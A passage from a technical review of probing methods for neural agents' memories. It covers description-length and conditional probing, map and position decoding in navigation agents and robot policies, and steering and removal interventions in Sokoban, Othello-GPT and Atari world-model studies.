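where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels. No one actually sends anything. The researcher trains the probe on growing subsets of the data and adds up its cross-entropy on each following block.

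Here is the calculation for 800 frames from the grid with four rooms, again with invented numbers:

| Frames sent | Bits per room label | Total for rooms | Bits per colour label | Total for colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.9 | 190 |
| 201–400 | 0.2 | 40 | 1.2 | 240 |
| 401–800 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.3 | 120 |
| All 800 | | 330 | | 750 |

Without a probe, encoding either set of labels would take 1,600 bits. A large MLP might end up almost equally accurate on rooms and colours, but encoding the colours takes more than twice as many bits because the MLP needs far more examples to learn them.

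Voita and Titov found the same pattern in ELMo's word vectors, the layer below those that use context. An MLP probe scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags needed a longer online code (302 kilobits, compared with 173). Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of ten probe designs, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. For parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with the untrained one, and the codes were 192 and 294 kilobits.

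A variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results. It also pruned the probe during training, leaving far fewer hidden units for real tags than for random ones.

Online coding is closely related to the learning curves that Pimentel and Cotterell use to measure ease of extraction, since both give better scores to representations from which a probe learns quickly. The codelength depends on the probe's architecture and is hard to interpret without another codelength for comparison. With an agent's recordings, each block should consist of whole episodes to avoid leakage between neighbouring frames.

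### Conditioning on a known correlate

A researcher may already know something that predicts the label, such as the time step or the agent's own position, and want to know what the representation adds. The obvious approach is to train one probe on the representation z and another on the known correlate B, then subtract their scores. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this can mislead when z and B hold different parts of the answer. They give B to both probes instead:

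conditional score = score([B; z]) − score([B; 0]).

The square brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end, and the 0 is a vector of zeros in place of the representation.

Suppose a network in the toy corridor stores the offset to the key but not the agent's position. Neither the offset nor the position alone predicts the key's cell well, so subtracting one probe score from the other might give almost zero. But the key's cell is the sum of the two, so a linear probe given both always predicts it correctly, and the conditional score counts the offset as information in the network.

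In the grid example, B would be the agent's coordinates. These determine the room, so the conditional score would be close to zero, and the linear probe's selectivity of 55 would not be evidence that the network represents rooms separately from the coordinates.

Conditioning changed a conclusion about RoBERTa, another language model. The ordinary comparison suggested that its later layers lose information about parts of speech. When Hewitt and colleagues gave the probe the word's initial vector as B, they found that the later layers kept the information that came from context and lost information that the initial vector already contained.

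The probe must be able to combine B with z. A linear probe, for example, cannot use the agent's heading to turn a relative position into a position on the map. With limited data, the extra inputs can also make a probe worse. Pimentel and colleagues extracted 0.13 bits less information about Turkish parts of speech from BERT's vectors than from vectors that ignore context. They attribute this to the difficulty of training good probes on finite data.

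Another way to remove a correlate is to compare only cases in which it is the same. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* formed 4,605 pairs of frames from the same task and time step but with clearly different success values. The probe on Pi0.5 ranked 94.2% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50.1% when the labels within pairs were swapped at random. This rules out task identity and elapsed time as explanations, but the current image could still explain the result, because a trial that is going wrong may look different.

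### Matching controls to explanations

| Rival explanation | Control | Tell-tale result |
|---|---|---|
| The label rarely changes | Constant predictor | The constant scores almost as well |
| The time step or task gives the label away | Probe on the time step or task alone; matched pairs | The simple probe scores almost as well, or accuracy on pairs falls to 50% |
| The fact is visible now | Probe on the observation or a memoryless encoder | The current view scores as well as the memory |
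| The architecture preserves the fact without training | Same network with random weights, fed the same trajectories | The untrained network scores as well |
| The probe memorised the labels | Control task or online code | Random labels score as well, or cost no more bits |
| The representation only repeats a known correlate | Conditional probing | Adding the representation does not raise the score |
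| A low score reflects the inputs or architecture | Supervised network | The supervised network also scores low |

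## What probes have recovered: positions, maps and self-location

Probing studies have recovered agents' positions, maps of their surroundings, the locations of objects and parts of their future routes. The studies differ greatly in their controls, so similar scores can support very different conclusions.

### Position and map in a random city

Gregor and colleagues tested how the training objective affects what a network stores about its surroundings. Their Random City environment is a flat plane with coloured boxes for buildings, rearranged every episode. A scripted policy walked the agent between random points, so reward played no part in this experiment. The networks received only first-person images and actions. The researchers then trained a one-layer MLP to predict the agent's position and heading from each network's memory, and a convolutional network to draw the city from above.

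During training, a separate recurrent network starts from the memory at a random moment and receives only the agent's subsequent actions. It has to predict what the agent will see up to a set number of steps later. Gregor and colleagues compared three forms of this prediction:

- In contrastive training, the network has to tell the true future frame from frames of other moments and other episodes.
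- In deterministic training, it outputs a single image.
- In generative training, it outputs a probability distribution over images, so it can represent several possible views.

The number of steps matters because consecutive frames are similar, so a network can predict the next frame from the last few without storing anything about the rest of the city. To predict the view twelve steps later, after the agent has turned round, it must have stored what was behind the agent.

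Predicting further ahead made both position and map easier to decode for all three objectives, up to a point. Contrastive training gave the most accurate positions at every prediction length but poor maps, so a network can encode the agent's position well while storing little about its surroundings. Generative training gave the best maps and gained the most from longer predictions. Its decoded maps still showed buildings that had left the agent's view.

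Gregor and colleagues suggest that a contrastive network needs an accurate position to help it tell one moment of an episode from another, but hardly needs a map to tell episodes apart, because two random cities already look different. *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Avila Pires and colleagues, 2020) offers a similar explanation for why contrastively trained agents earned lower rewards on a set of 30 varied tasks. Neither paper tested the explanation directly, for example by training on cities that all look alike.

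The map errors are harder to interpret than the rankings. The mean squared error was about 160 for a contrastive network that predicted one step ahead, and about 117 for a generative network that predicted up to twelve steps ahead and had an additional memory. Because the networks differ in prediction length and memory as well as objective, we cannot attribute the 27% reduction to the objective alone. The paper also reports no error for a constant prediction or an untrained network, so we cannot rescale the scores as we did for the Memory Maze.

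The best network's additional memory is a Kanerva memory, which merges new information with old. The design that keeps every past vector may have a lower map score because the probe receives so little of its memory. That memory has up to 1,350 slots of 200 numbers each, and the probe gets only what a few reads retrieve. With three reads, the number specified in the agent's settings, the probe would receive 600 numbers summarising up to 270,000.

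Maps were harder to decode when reinforcement learning also shaped the agent's memory. In a set of 3D mazes, the map probe's error varied widely during training. Gregor and colleagues could not tell whether the memory was losing the map or storing it in a form that changed faster than the probe could learn it. Training a new probe on a frozen copy of the agent would remove the second possibility. In a large natural landscape, where the agent earned rewards by collecting blocks, the probe recovered an approximate map, but areas faded from it the longer they were out of the agent's sight.

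### Collisions and floor plans in blind navigators

An agent that sees its surroundings can navigate partly by reacting to the current view. To rule this out, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without vision, touch or hearing in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. At each step, the agent received only its position and heading relative to its starting point, the coordinates of its goal and its own last action. It earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for stopping there. Its memory was a recurrent network, and neither its design nor its training favoured maps.

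The agent reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in simulated copies of real houses it had never entered. Its path efficiency, which is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, averaged 62.9% over all episodes, with failures counted as 0. An algorithm that headed for the goal and followed walls when it hit them had a path efficiency of only 46%, even with an oracle telling it whether to turn left or right.

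The researchers first probed for collisions, which the agent has no sensor for. A linear probe of the agent's memory was 98% accurate on held-out data at predicting whether the last action had ended in a collision. A sparse probe using only 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers still reached 96%, so the information is very easy to extract.

The paper compares the 98% accuracy with the 50% that random guessing would get, but always guessing "no collision" would beat 50% if collisions were rare. The collision is also only one step old, and the agent can infer it from having tried to move forward and barely changed position. An untrained recurrent network might preserve enough of these inputs for a linear probe to do well, but the paper reports no such control for collisions. The result shows that the memory holds a useful fact that no single input contains, but it is not evidence of a map.

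For the floor plan, the researchers trained a convolutional decoder on the memory at the end of each episode. It predicted which cells of a 96 × 96 grid were free to walk on, within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored the result by intersection over union,

IoU = cells in both areas / cells in at least one of them,

where the two areas are the predicted one and the true one. The average IoU was 32.5% for the trained agent's memory. For an untrained network moved along the same paths, it was 12.5%. If the predicted and true areas are equally large, an IoU of 32.5% means that they share about 49% of their cells, and 12.5% means that they share about 22%. So the decoded maps are rough, but training clearly made the floor plan more recoverable.

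Some of the map comes from the decoder. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a parallel wall that the agent had never touched. The decoder can learn from its training houses that corridors have two sides. Wijmans and colleagues therefore describe the memory as necessary but not sufficient for these predictions. Giving a decoder the agent's recorded path and collisions directly would have provided a useful upper bound, because a blind agent has no other evidence about the walls.

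These probes could not test self-location as the Random City probe did, because the blind agent receives its position as an input. Decoding that position from its memory would show only that the network had retained it.

### Giving one agent's memory to another

Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether the stored information could help another agent navigate better. After one agent (the donor) reached its goal, they copied its final memory into a second agent of the same design (the recipient) and gave it the same starting point and goal. They had trained the recipient by reinforcement learning to start with a donor's memory, leaving the donor unchanged during this training. Both agents were new to the test houses, so anything the recipient knew about a house at the start came from the donor's memory.

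| Agent | Path efficiency (%) |
|---|---|
| Donor | 62.9 |
| Recipient with an empty memory | about 72 |
| Recipient with an untrained network's memory | about 72 |
| Recipient with the donor's memory | 85.0 |

The recipient beats the donor by 22 points, but a recipient with an empty memory also beats it by about 9, so only about 13 points depend on the content of the memory. The scoring explains part of the 9 points. The researchers dropped the 5% of episodes in which the donor failed, since there was no completed journey to pass on, but these episodes count as 0 in the donor's average. Without them, the donor's efficiency would be 62.9 / 0.951, or about 66%. The other 6 points or so have no clear explanation.

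A gain of 13 points over both controls is still strong evidence that the memory contains useful information about the house. The recipient did equally well when it had to return from the goal to the start, so the memory is more than a list of moves to repeat. The recipient also took shortcuts, sometimes cutting across the corner of a room where the donor had walked along the sides. On episodes where the donor's path had been less efficient than average, the recipient's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point the donor had visited, and 0.55 metres on the return journey.

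The recipient works like a very strong probe that outputs a route instead of a label. Its success shows that a network of the same design can learn to navigate using the stored information. The donor may navigate differently, because the recipient has its own weights and learned to use the memory in separate training.

Another test shows that the original agent depends on its memory. Wijmans and colleagues limited that memory to the most recent steps. The agent almost always failed when it could remember only one step, and its performance kept improving as the limit rose to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of walking. Because the limit removes all older information, the test cannot show whether the agent needs to remember the floor plan or something else, such as which directions it has already tried.

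### Forgotten detours

The blind agents often walked into a dead end and had to come back. In 216 hand-labelled episodes, 62% contained at least one such detour, and the average detour took 101 steps. To test whether the agents' memory retained these detours, the researchers trained MLP probes to predict where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier.

The average error was 1.0 metre for positions 100 steps back. Probes trained on memories from unrelated episodes had an error of 3.2 metres, so the memory holds information about the agent's past path. But the errors were larger for positions on detours than on the rest of the path. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its detours and keeps what matters for reaching the goal.

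This would help to explain the recipient's shorter routes, which left out many of the donor's detours. But the larger errors could also arise if the memory had stored the detours in a form that was hard to extract. A probe that could recover only the start and the current position might guess a fairly direct path between them, and this guess would be worst on a detour.

### Agents with a depth camera

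One might expect an agent with a depth camera to store a better map, because it receives far more information about the walls. When Wijmans and colleagues trained the same map decoder on the memory of such an agent, the two measures they used disagreed:

| Memory | IoU (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent with a depth camera | 40.1 | 61.8 |
| Untrained network with a depth camera | 42.9 | 53.1 |

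Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on free cells and the accuracy on all other cells. If 43% of the cells are free, a decoder that marks every cell as free has an IoU of 43%. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, because it gets every free cell right and every other cell wrong. The untrained network's scores are similar, so its higher IoU is weak evidence that it stores a better map. The trained agent has higher balanced accuracy, but its 61.8% is not far above chance. The paper treats the results as inconclusive.

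The absolute IoU scores do not show that depth-camera agents store better maps than blind ones, because the researchers tested the two kinds of agent on different sets of houses, and even the untrained network scores higher with a camera.

Agents with a depth camera solve this navigation task almost perfectly, so success at navigation does not imply that a probe can recover a map. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that the camera makes simpler strategies possible, and that such an agent may need only a sparse record of how places connect, since it can see the details when it gets there. A grid decoder could miss such a record. The memory transplant cannot show whether the agent keeps one, because a depth-camera agent already takes nearly the shortest path and a recipient would have little room to improve.

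The training environment also matters. Blind agents trained in one house with fixed coordinates learned its shortest paths and stopped following walls. They succeeded every time in that house and never in a new one. Such an agent can store information about the house in its weights, so it has little need to build a map in memory. Agents that enter a new house every episode can store this information only in memory.

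These results support the view that training on a task selects what an agent keeps in memory. The blind agent needs information about walls it has touched and can get it only from memory, so training favours storing it. An agent that can look again, or that always works in the same house, gains less from storing it.

### A robot in a real building

Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, extended this kind of analysis to a physical robot. They trained a policy in simulation, with a realistic model of how the robot accelerates and brakes, and then ran 262 navigation episodes in a real building. The policy received colour images, depth readings, two estimates of the robot's position and velocity, and the coordinates of the goal. It reached the goal in 92.5% of the main test episodes.

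One set of probes predicted the robot's position and heading over the next 20 steps, or about six seconds. The researchers trained and scored these probes in simulated houses that were not in the training set.

| Probe | Position error (m) |
|---|---|
| Linear, from the memory alone | 0.767 |
| The agent's own recurrent network, run forward without new observations | 0.564 |
| Linear, also given the goal and the latest action before each predicted position | 0.441 |

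At the maximum speed of 1 metre per second, the robot could travel about six metres in this time, so an error of 0.77 metres looks small. Janny and colleagues argue that such accuracy requires a short-term plan in the memory, because the future position depends on actions the robot has not taken yet. But the policy receives the robot's current velocity, and a probe could do fairly well by extrapolating in the same direction. A baseline that did this would show how much of the accuracy comes from a plan.

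To predict the robot's position 20 steps ahead, the probe uses both the memory and the action the robot will take at step 19. The lowest error, 0.441 metres, is therefore an improvement on 0.767 at least partly because the researchers supplied that future action.

Another probe produced a map of the 3 × 3 metres around the robot. The map matched the real building well, even around doors and glass walls, although the researchers had trained the probe entirely on simulated houses. Its errors were large in the area the depth sensors could not cover, which suggests that the map came mostly from the robot's current sensor readings. A probe on the sensor readings alone, or on an untrained copy of the policy, would help to show what the memory added, but the paper reports neither.

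Erasing the memory gave mixed results. When the researchers erased it every three seconds, success fell from 100% to 75%, and the robot got stuck because it could no longer tell where it had already looked. Each condition had at most 20 episodes, so the fall amounts to five episodes or fewer. In the standard set-up, they already erased the memory when the robot came within two metres of its goal. Without this reset, success was 40%, because old information made the robot stop too early.

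The study found no evidence of correct long-term plans. The robot sometimes turned into a visibly blocked passage that a person would have ruled out from the same view.

### Objects and actions in a robot policy

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, probed OpenVLA, a VLA model built on the language model Llama 2, for facts about objects. They wanted to pass these facts to a separate reasoning program that could monitor the robot while it worked. Their labels were true-or-false statements about object states (relations such as whether a bowl was on a plate) and action states (whether the robot had grasped an object or should move towards it).

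The researchers trained one linear probe for each group on each of the model's 33 sets of activations. Accuracy was above 0.90 in most layers and clearly lower at the input to the first layer. They had expected object states to be easiest to decode from early layers and action states from late ones, but they found no such pattern.

The data made probing easy, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. They used five successful episodes of each of ten tasks. All ten tasks took place in the same scene, with only two bowls changing position, and the robot always put one of the bowls on the same plate. They split the data by episode, but the training and test episodes had the same tasks and object layouts, so a probe that recognised the task could predict most of the relations.

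Lu and colleagues removed only the labels that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames, so an accuracy of 0.90 could be worse than a constant prediction for some of the remaining labels. The paper doesn't report a constant baseline or compare OpenVLA with an untrained network or a general image encoder. The results are consistent with OpenVLA representing these facts, but they are weak evidence that it learned to represent them from its robot training.

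### A language model's map of a grid

Language models can also act as agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B moved through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. The prompt showed the complete grid as text, with one symbol per cell, and the model reasoned in words before choosing each move. The researchers read the model's activations at the last three tokens before it began reasoning and again at the end of the reasoning.

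Their probe took these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether that cell was the agent's position, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside a smaller grid. Repeating this for every cell produced a map. An MLP probe classified about 70% of the cells correctly. Its best result was 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe got 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the environment nonlinearly.

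The design of the probe offers another explanation. A linear probe gives each possible answer a score,

score = w · activations + a · x + b · y + c,

where x and y are the coordinates of the cell in question. The activations add the same amount to the score for "agent" in every cell of the grid. This leaves a linear probe almost no way to mark a different cell when the agent's stored position changes, even if the activations contain that position as two plain numbers. It would have to compare the stored position with x and y, which takes a nonlinear calculation.

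A probe for the agent's distance to the goal supports this reading. It did not have to match anything with a cell, and its linear version had a higher R² than the MLP both before reasoning (0.42 against 0.40) and after it (0.47 against 0.36). A linear probe that predicted the agent's two coordinates directly would be a fairer test of how the model stores them.

The map's quality varied with what was in the cell. The MLP probe found 72–100% of the agent's cells and 83–99% of the goal cells, depending on the size of the grid, but it also put both labels on many neighbouring cells, which lowered its precision. Training encouraged this error because the researchers repeated the rare labels until they were as common as the most frequent one. When they took only the most probable cell, it was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids. Information about walls was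 less detailed.

An accuracy of 70% is also hard to interpret without a baseline that uses only the coordinates. The example grids in the prompt have walls around the edge. If the test grids do too, a probe can correctly label 40 of the 121 cells in an 11 × 11 grid without using the activations.

After the model reasoned, the decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the representation from the layout towards the choice of action. The result shows only that the layout was harder to decode at the probed tokens. The model may still have access to it, since the grid is still in the prompt and the attention layers can read it again.

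The researchers also compared the model's moves with its decoded maps. On average, 82.5% of the moves were optimal on the decoded map and about 87% on the true grid, so the decoded map explained behaviour slightly less well. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Some of these matches must be luck, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal.

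In a preliminary intervention, Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal was in a different position. Replacing activations in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens where the probes had worked. Replacing them in all layers at once changed the move, but only at the grid tokens or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so this does not isolate the information that the probes decoded.

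### Which results support task-agnostic storage

Only some of the studies test whether an agent's memory holds information about the environment beyond the agent's current observation.

| System | Probe target | Probe | Control for the representation | Does the agent observe the fact when probed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random City networks | Position and heading | One-layer MLP | Other training objectives | Not directly |
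| Random City networks | Map from above | Convolutional | Other training objectives | Only in part |
| Blind navigators | Collision on the last step | Linear | None | No |
| Blind navigators | Floor plan near the path | Convolutional | Untrained network | No |
| Depth-camera navigator | Floor plan near the path | Convolutional | Untrained network | Only in part |
| Real robot | Own future position | Linear | None | No |
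| Real robot | Map of the nearest 3 × 3 m | Not specified | None | Mostly |
| OpenVLA | Object and action states | Linear | None | Mostly |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Contents of each cell | Linear and MLP | None | Yes |

The floor plans decoded from the blind navigators are the best evidence here that an agent trained only on reward stores task-agnostic information. The agents never saw the walls, the test houses were new to both the agent and the decoder, and an untrained network on the same paths scored much lower. The Random City maps suggest that networks trained to predict also store such information, since the maps include buildings that were no longer in view. The Memory Maze provides stronger evidence for these networks because it has both untrained and memoryless controls.

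The probes of the real robot, OpenVLA and GPT-OSS-20B show that some information about the surroundings reaches the activations. This is evidence of perception or reading but not of memory, because the robot's sensors covered most of the area its map probe had to reconstruct, OpenVLA's camera showed most of the objects, and GPT-OSS-20B had the whole grid in its prompt.

Even for the blind navigators, the claim has to be narrow, because the researchers decoded the floor plan only near the agent's path to one particular goal. They did not score the map separately for rooms the agent had entered on a detour. If the memory were a general record of the house, a probe should recover those rooms as accurately as the ones on the direct route. The larger errors for positions on detours suggest that it would not.

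## Intervening to test whether the agent uses what was decoded

A probe can perfectly decode a fact that the agent never uses. Suppose an agent in a corridor has to walk to a lamp, and its representation holds three numbers: the lamp's cell (z₁), the agent's own cell (z₂) and the wall colour (z₃, 1 for red and 0 for blue). The policy moves right if z₁ − z₂ is positive, moves left if it is negative and stops if it is zero. A linear probe decodes all three facts perfectly because each is one of the numbers, but the policy doesn't use the wall colour.

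Changing some of these numbers shows which ones affect the action:

| Change | Representation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 4, 1) | Right |
| Wall colour from red to blue | (6, 4, 0) | Right |
| Lamp from cell 6 to cell 2 | (2, 4, 1) | Left |
| Lamp and agent both one cell further on | (7, 5, 1) | Right |

No value of z₃ changes the action, so the agent stores the colour without using it. Changing z₁ makes the agent turn around, so it uses the lamp's position. In the last row, shifting both positions equally doesn't change the action, because the difference between them stays the same. A researcher who tried only this change might wrongly conclude that the agent used neither position.

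### Steering, removal and patching

In a real network the researcher cannot read the policy's rule directly and has to infer it from such changes. Steering pushes the representation towards a different value of the fact:

1. Train a linear probe for the fact and scale its weight vector to length 1. Call the result w.
2. Write down what the agent should do differently if it uses the fact.
3. Run the agent, replacing z with z + αw, where α sets the size and sign of the push.
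4. Count how often the predicted behaviour occurs, and repeat the test with random vectors of the same length.

In the toy policy, the probe for the lamp's cell has w = (1, 0, 0), and α = −4 moves the lamp from cell 6 to cell 2.

Removal deletes the component along the probe's direction:

z′ = z − (w · z)w.

Removing a probe's directions from the representation makes that probe give the same answer for every input, but a new probe may still find the fact along another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore train a probe, project out its directions and train another, repeating this until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. They compare the resulting drop in the network's performance with the drop from removing the same number of random directions, because any large deletion can reduce performance.

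They tested this on the language model BERT, which predicted words with an accuracy of 94% before any removal:

| Fact removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy, random directions removed (%) | Word accuracy, fact removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
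| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |

A probe could find where phrases start from BERT's vectors, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information hurt them far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. Removing that information meant removing 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, which ruins BERT's predictions whichever directions one picks.

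A network may use a fact even if removing that fact from its representations doesn't hurt its performance. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), a study of natural language inference, removed information about the label that a classifier had to output, and the classifier's performance did not fall.

The paper also proposes the opposite test, which keeps only the directions the probes found and checks whether the network can still do its task.

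Removal also has to put some value in place of the old one. In the toy policy, deleting z₁ sets the lamp's cell to 0, so the agent always walks left. Patching avoids this by using values from another episode:

1. Record two episodes that differ, as far as possible, only in the fact, such as the same corridor with the lamp in a different place.
2. Run the agent in episode B, but replace its activations at one step with those from episode A. To test a single direction, replace only the component along w: z_B′ = z_B + (w · z_A − w · z_B)w.
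3. Check whether the agent now acts as the fact in episode A requires.

The memory transplant between blind navigators was similar, except that the recipient had trained with donated memories.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

An early test of this kind used Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only to predict the next move in the board game Othello from a list of past moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used nonlinear probes to decode the state of the board from the model's activations. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a board with one tile changed. The altered board had different legal moves, and the model's predictions changed accordingly, as the review *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes.

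*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) got the same result by adding a single vector at each layer. Linear probes worked once the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty, because the model stores each tile relative to the player whose turn it is. Both studies predicted specific changes in the output, which is much stronger evidence than showing only that it changed. But Othello-GPT only predicts legal moves and was not trained to win, so the result does not show how an agent pursuing a reward uses what it stores.

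### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues applied the method to an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board at every step.

The agent, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three recurrent layers and updates them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. The agent trained for 250 million steps and has no separate world model. The researchers asked whether it nevertheless plans ahead, and probed for two facts about each square:

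- Agent approach direction: the direction in which the agent will move the next time it steps onto the square, or "never".
- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

The researchers took these labels from 3,000 of the agent's own episodes to train the probes and another 1,000 to test them. A 1×1 probe reads the 32 numbers at one square and scores five possible answers, which takes 32 × 5 = 160 parameters. A 3×3 probe also reads the eight neighbouring squares and has 1,440 parameters.

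Both probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the raw observation. In one breakdown by answer, the raw-observation probe had an F1 of 0.90 for "never" and 0 for up, down and left, because it almost always answered "never". The probe on the agent's third layer had an F1 of 0.98 for "never" and between 0.80 and 0.84 for the four directions. Letting the probes on the agent's activations also read neighbouring squares helped very little, so the agent stores its plan for a square mostly at that square.

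This baseline is weak because a linear probe on a few squares of the raw board cannot work out a route. The comparison with it shows that the agent has computed the route, but a stronger program could also predict the route from the board. The evidence that the agent uses the route comes from the interventions.

The researchers designed 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The controls used random vectors of similar length.

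| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors (%) | Agent's path: random vectors (%) | Box's route: probe vectors (%) | Box's route: random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors sent the agent the long way surprisingly often. Their success rate varied widely across five sets of vectors, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points, so some sets must have worked well. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The clearest result is therefore for boxes at layer 3, where probe vectors succeeded in 80.6% of cases and random ones in 4.1%.

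Leaving out the "never" vectors lowered the success rate, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never". Vectors that were too large also worked less well, which the researchers attribute to activations outside the normal range.

The results of another test are harder to explain as general disruption. In 200 levels, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent failed all of these levels, but solved most of them when it had to stand still for a few steps first, which gave it time to improve its plan. Adding the right probe vectors let it solve levels without the extra time. The results depended on the layer. At layer 2, a vector for the agent's next step into the corridor worked well, while a vector for pushing the box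 out of the way did no better than random ones. At layer 3, the box vector worked much better than the agent vector. A failed intervention at one layer therefore does not show that the agent ignores the decoded fact.

Together, these tests are strong evidence that the agent acts on the plans the probes decode. The plans are task-specific, so the study does not show whether an agent uses a stored floor plan.

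### Ball and paddle in Atari world models

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens, one for each cell of a 4 × 4 grid, and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next image by diffusion, which means starting from noise and removing it gradually. These are the R² values for Breakout, taken from each model's best layer:

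| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, linear | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, MLP | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, MLP | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

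The paddle and the score are just as easy to decode from raw pixels, so only the ball's position is evidence that the models made anything easier to decode. The control scores far below zero suggest that the control probes overfitted, so the gain over a good baseline may be smaller than it appears in the table. In IRIS, the tokeniser that encodes each image already reaches 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer adds only 0.02.

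Zhang shifted the activations in layer 5 of IRIS along each probe's direction while the model predicted Breakout, and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence rose with the size of the shift, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

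The correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. For small shifts along any direction that affects the output, the KL divergence grows roughly as α². If the shifts are evenly spaced from zero, α² correlates at about 0.97 with |α|. A random direction could therefore produce the same correlation, and the paper reports no results for random directions. KL divergence also measures how much the output changed but not which part of it, so shifting the ball to the right might have altered the bricks.

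The changes were also small. At α = 40, the largest shift reported, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. The same α may correspond to a much larger movement of the paddle than of the ball, so the 16-fold difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies more on the paddle. A better test would turn the predicted tokens back into an image and check whether the ball had moved in the right direction by the right distance.

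Zhang also replaced tokens one at a time with zeros, an average or a random token. All three methods gave nearly the same ranking of token importance. In Breakout, the most important token covered part of the score and bricks, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. This shows that the model needs that part of the image. But each token carries everything in its part of the image, so the test cannot isolate the position of one object.

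### Steering a robot by predicted consequences

A robot policy raises a further problem, because changing its actions changes the scene it sees next. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore probe for what a physical quantity ψ, such as the height of a mug, will be after the robot carries out a sequence of actions u:

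ψ(after u) ≈ λ(x) · γ(u).

Here λ(x) is the representation in state x, and the probe's weights γ(u) depend on the actions. The weights come from the signature of the action sequence, a list of numbers that records how much of each action the robot takes and in what order. Order matters because turning and then driving takes the robot to a different place than driving and then turning. Jeong and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smooth physical systems, there is a representation that makes such probes as accurate as one likes, but they do not prove that training a VLA model produces it.

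They also prove a result about steering. Suppose a shift of size α changes the policy's probabilities from π₀ to

π_α(u) ∝ π₀(u) exp(α ψ(after u)).

The slope of the expected value of ψ with respect to α is then the variance of ψ under π_α, which cannot be negative, so increasing α never lowers the expected value. Real policies need not respond this way, so the researchers tested OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs eight actions at a time, on a task with two mugs and two plates.

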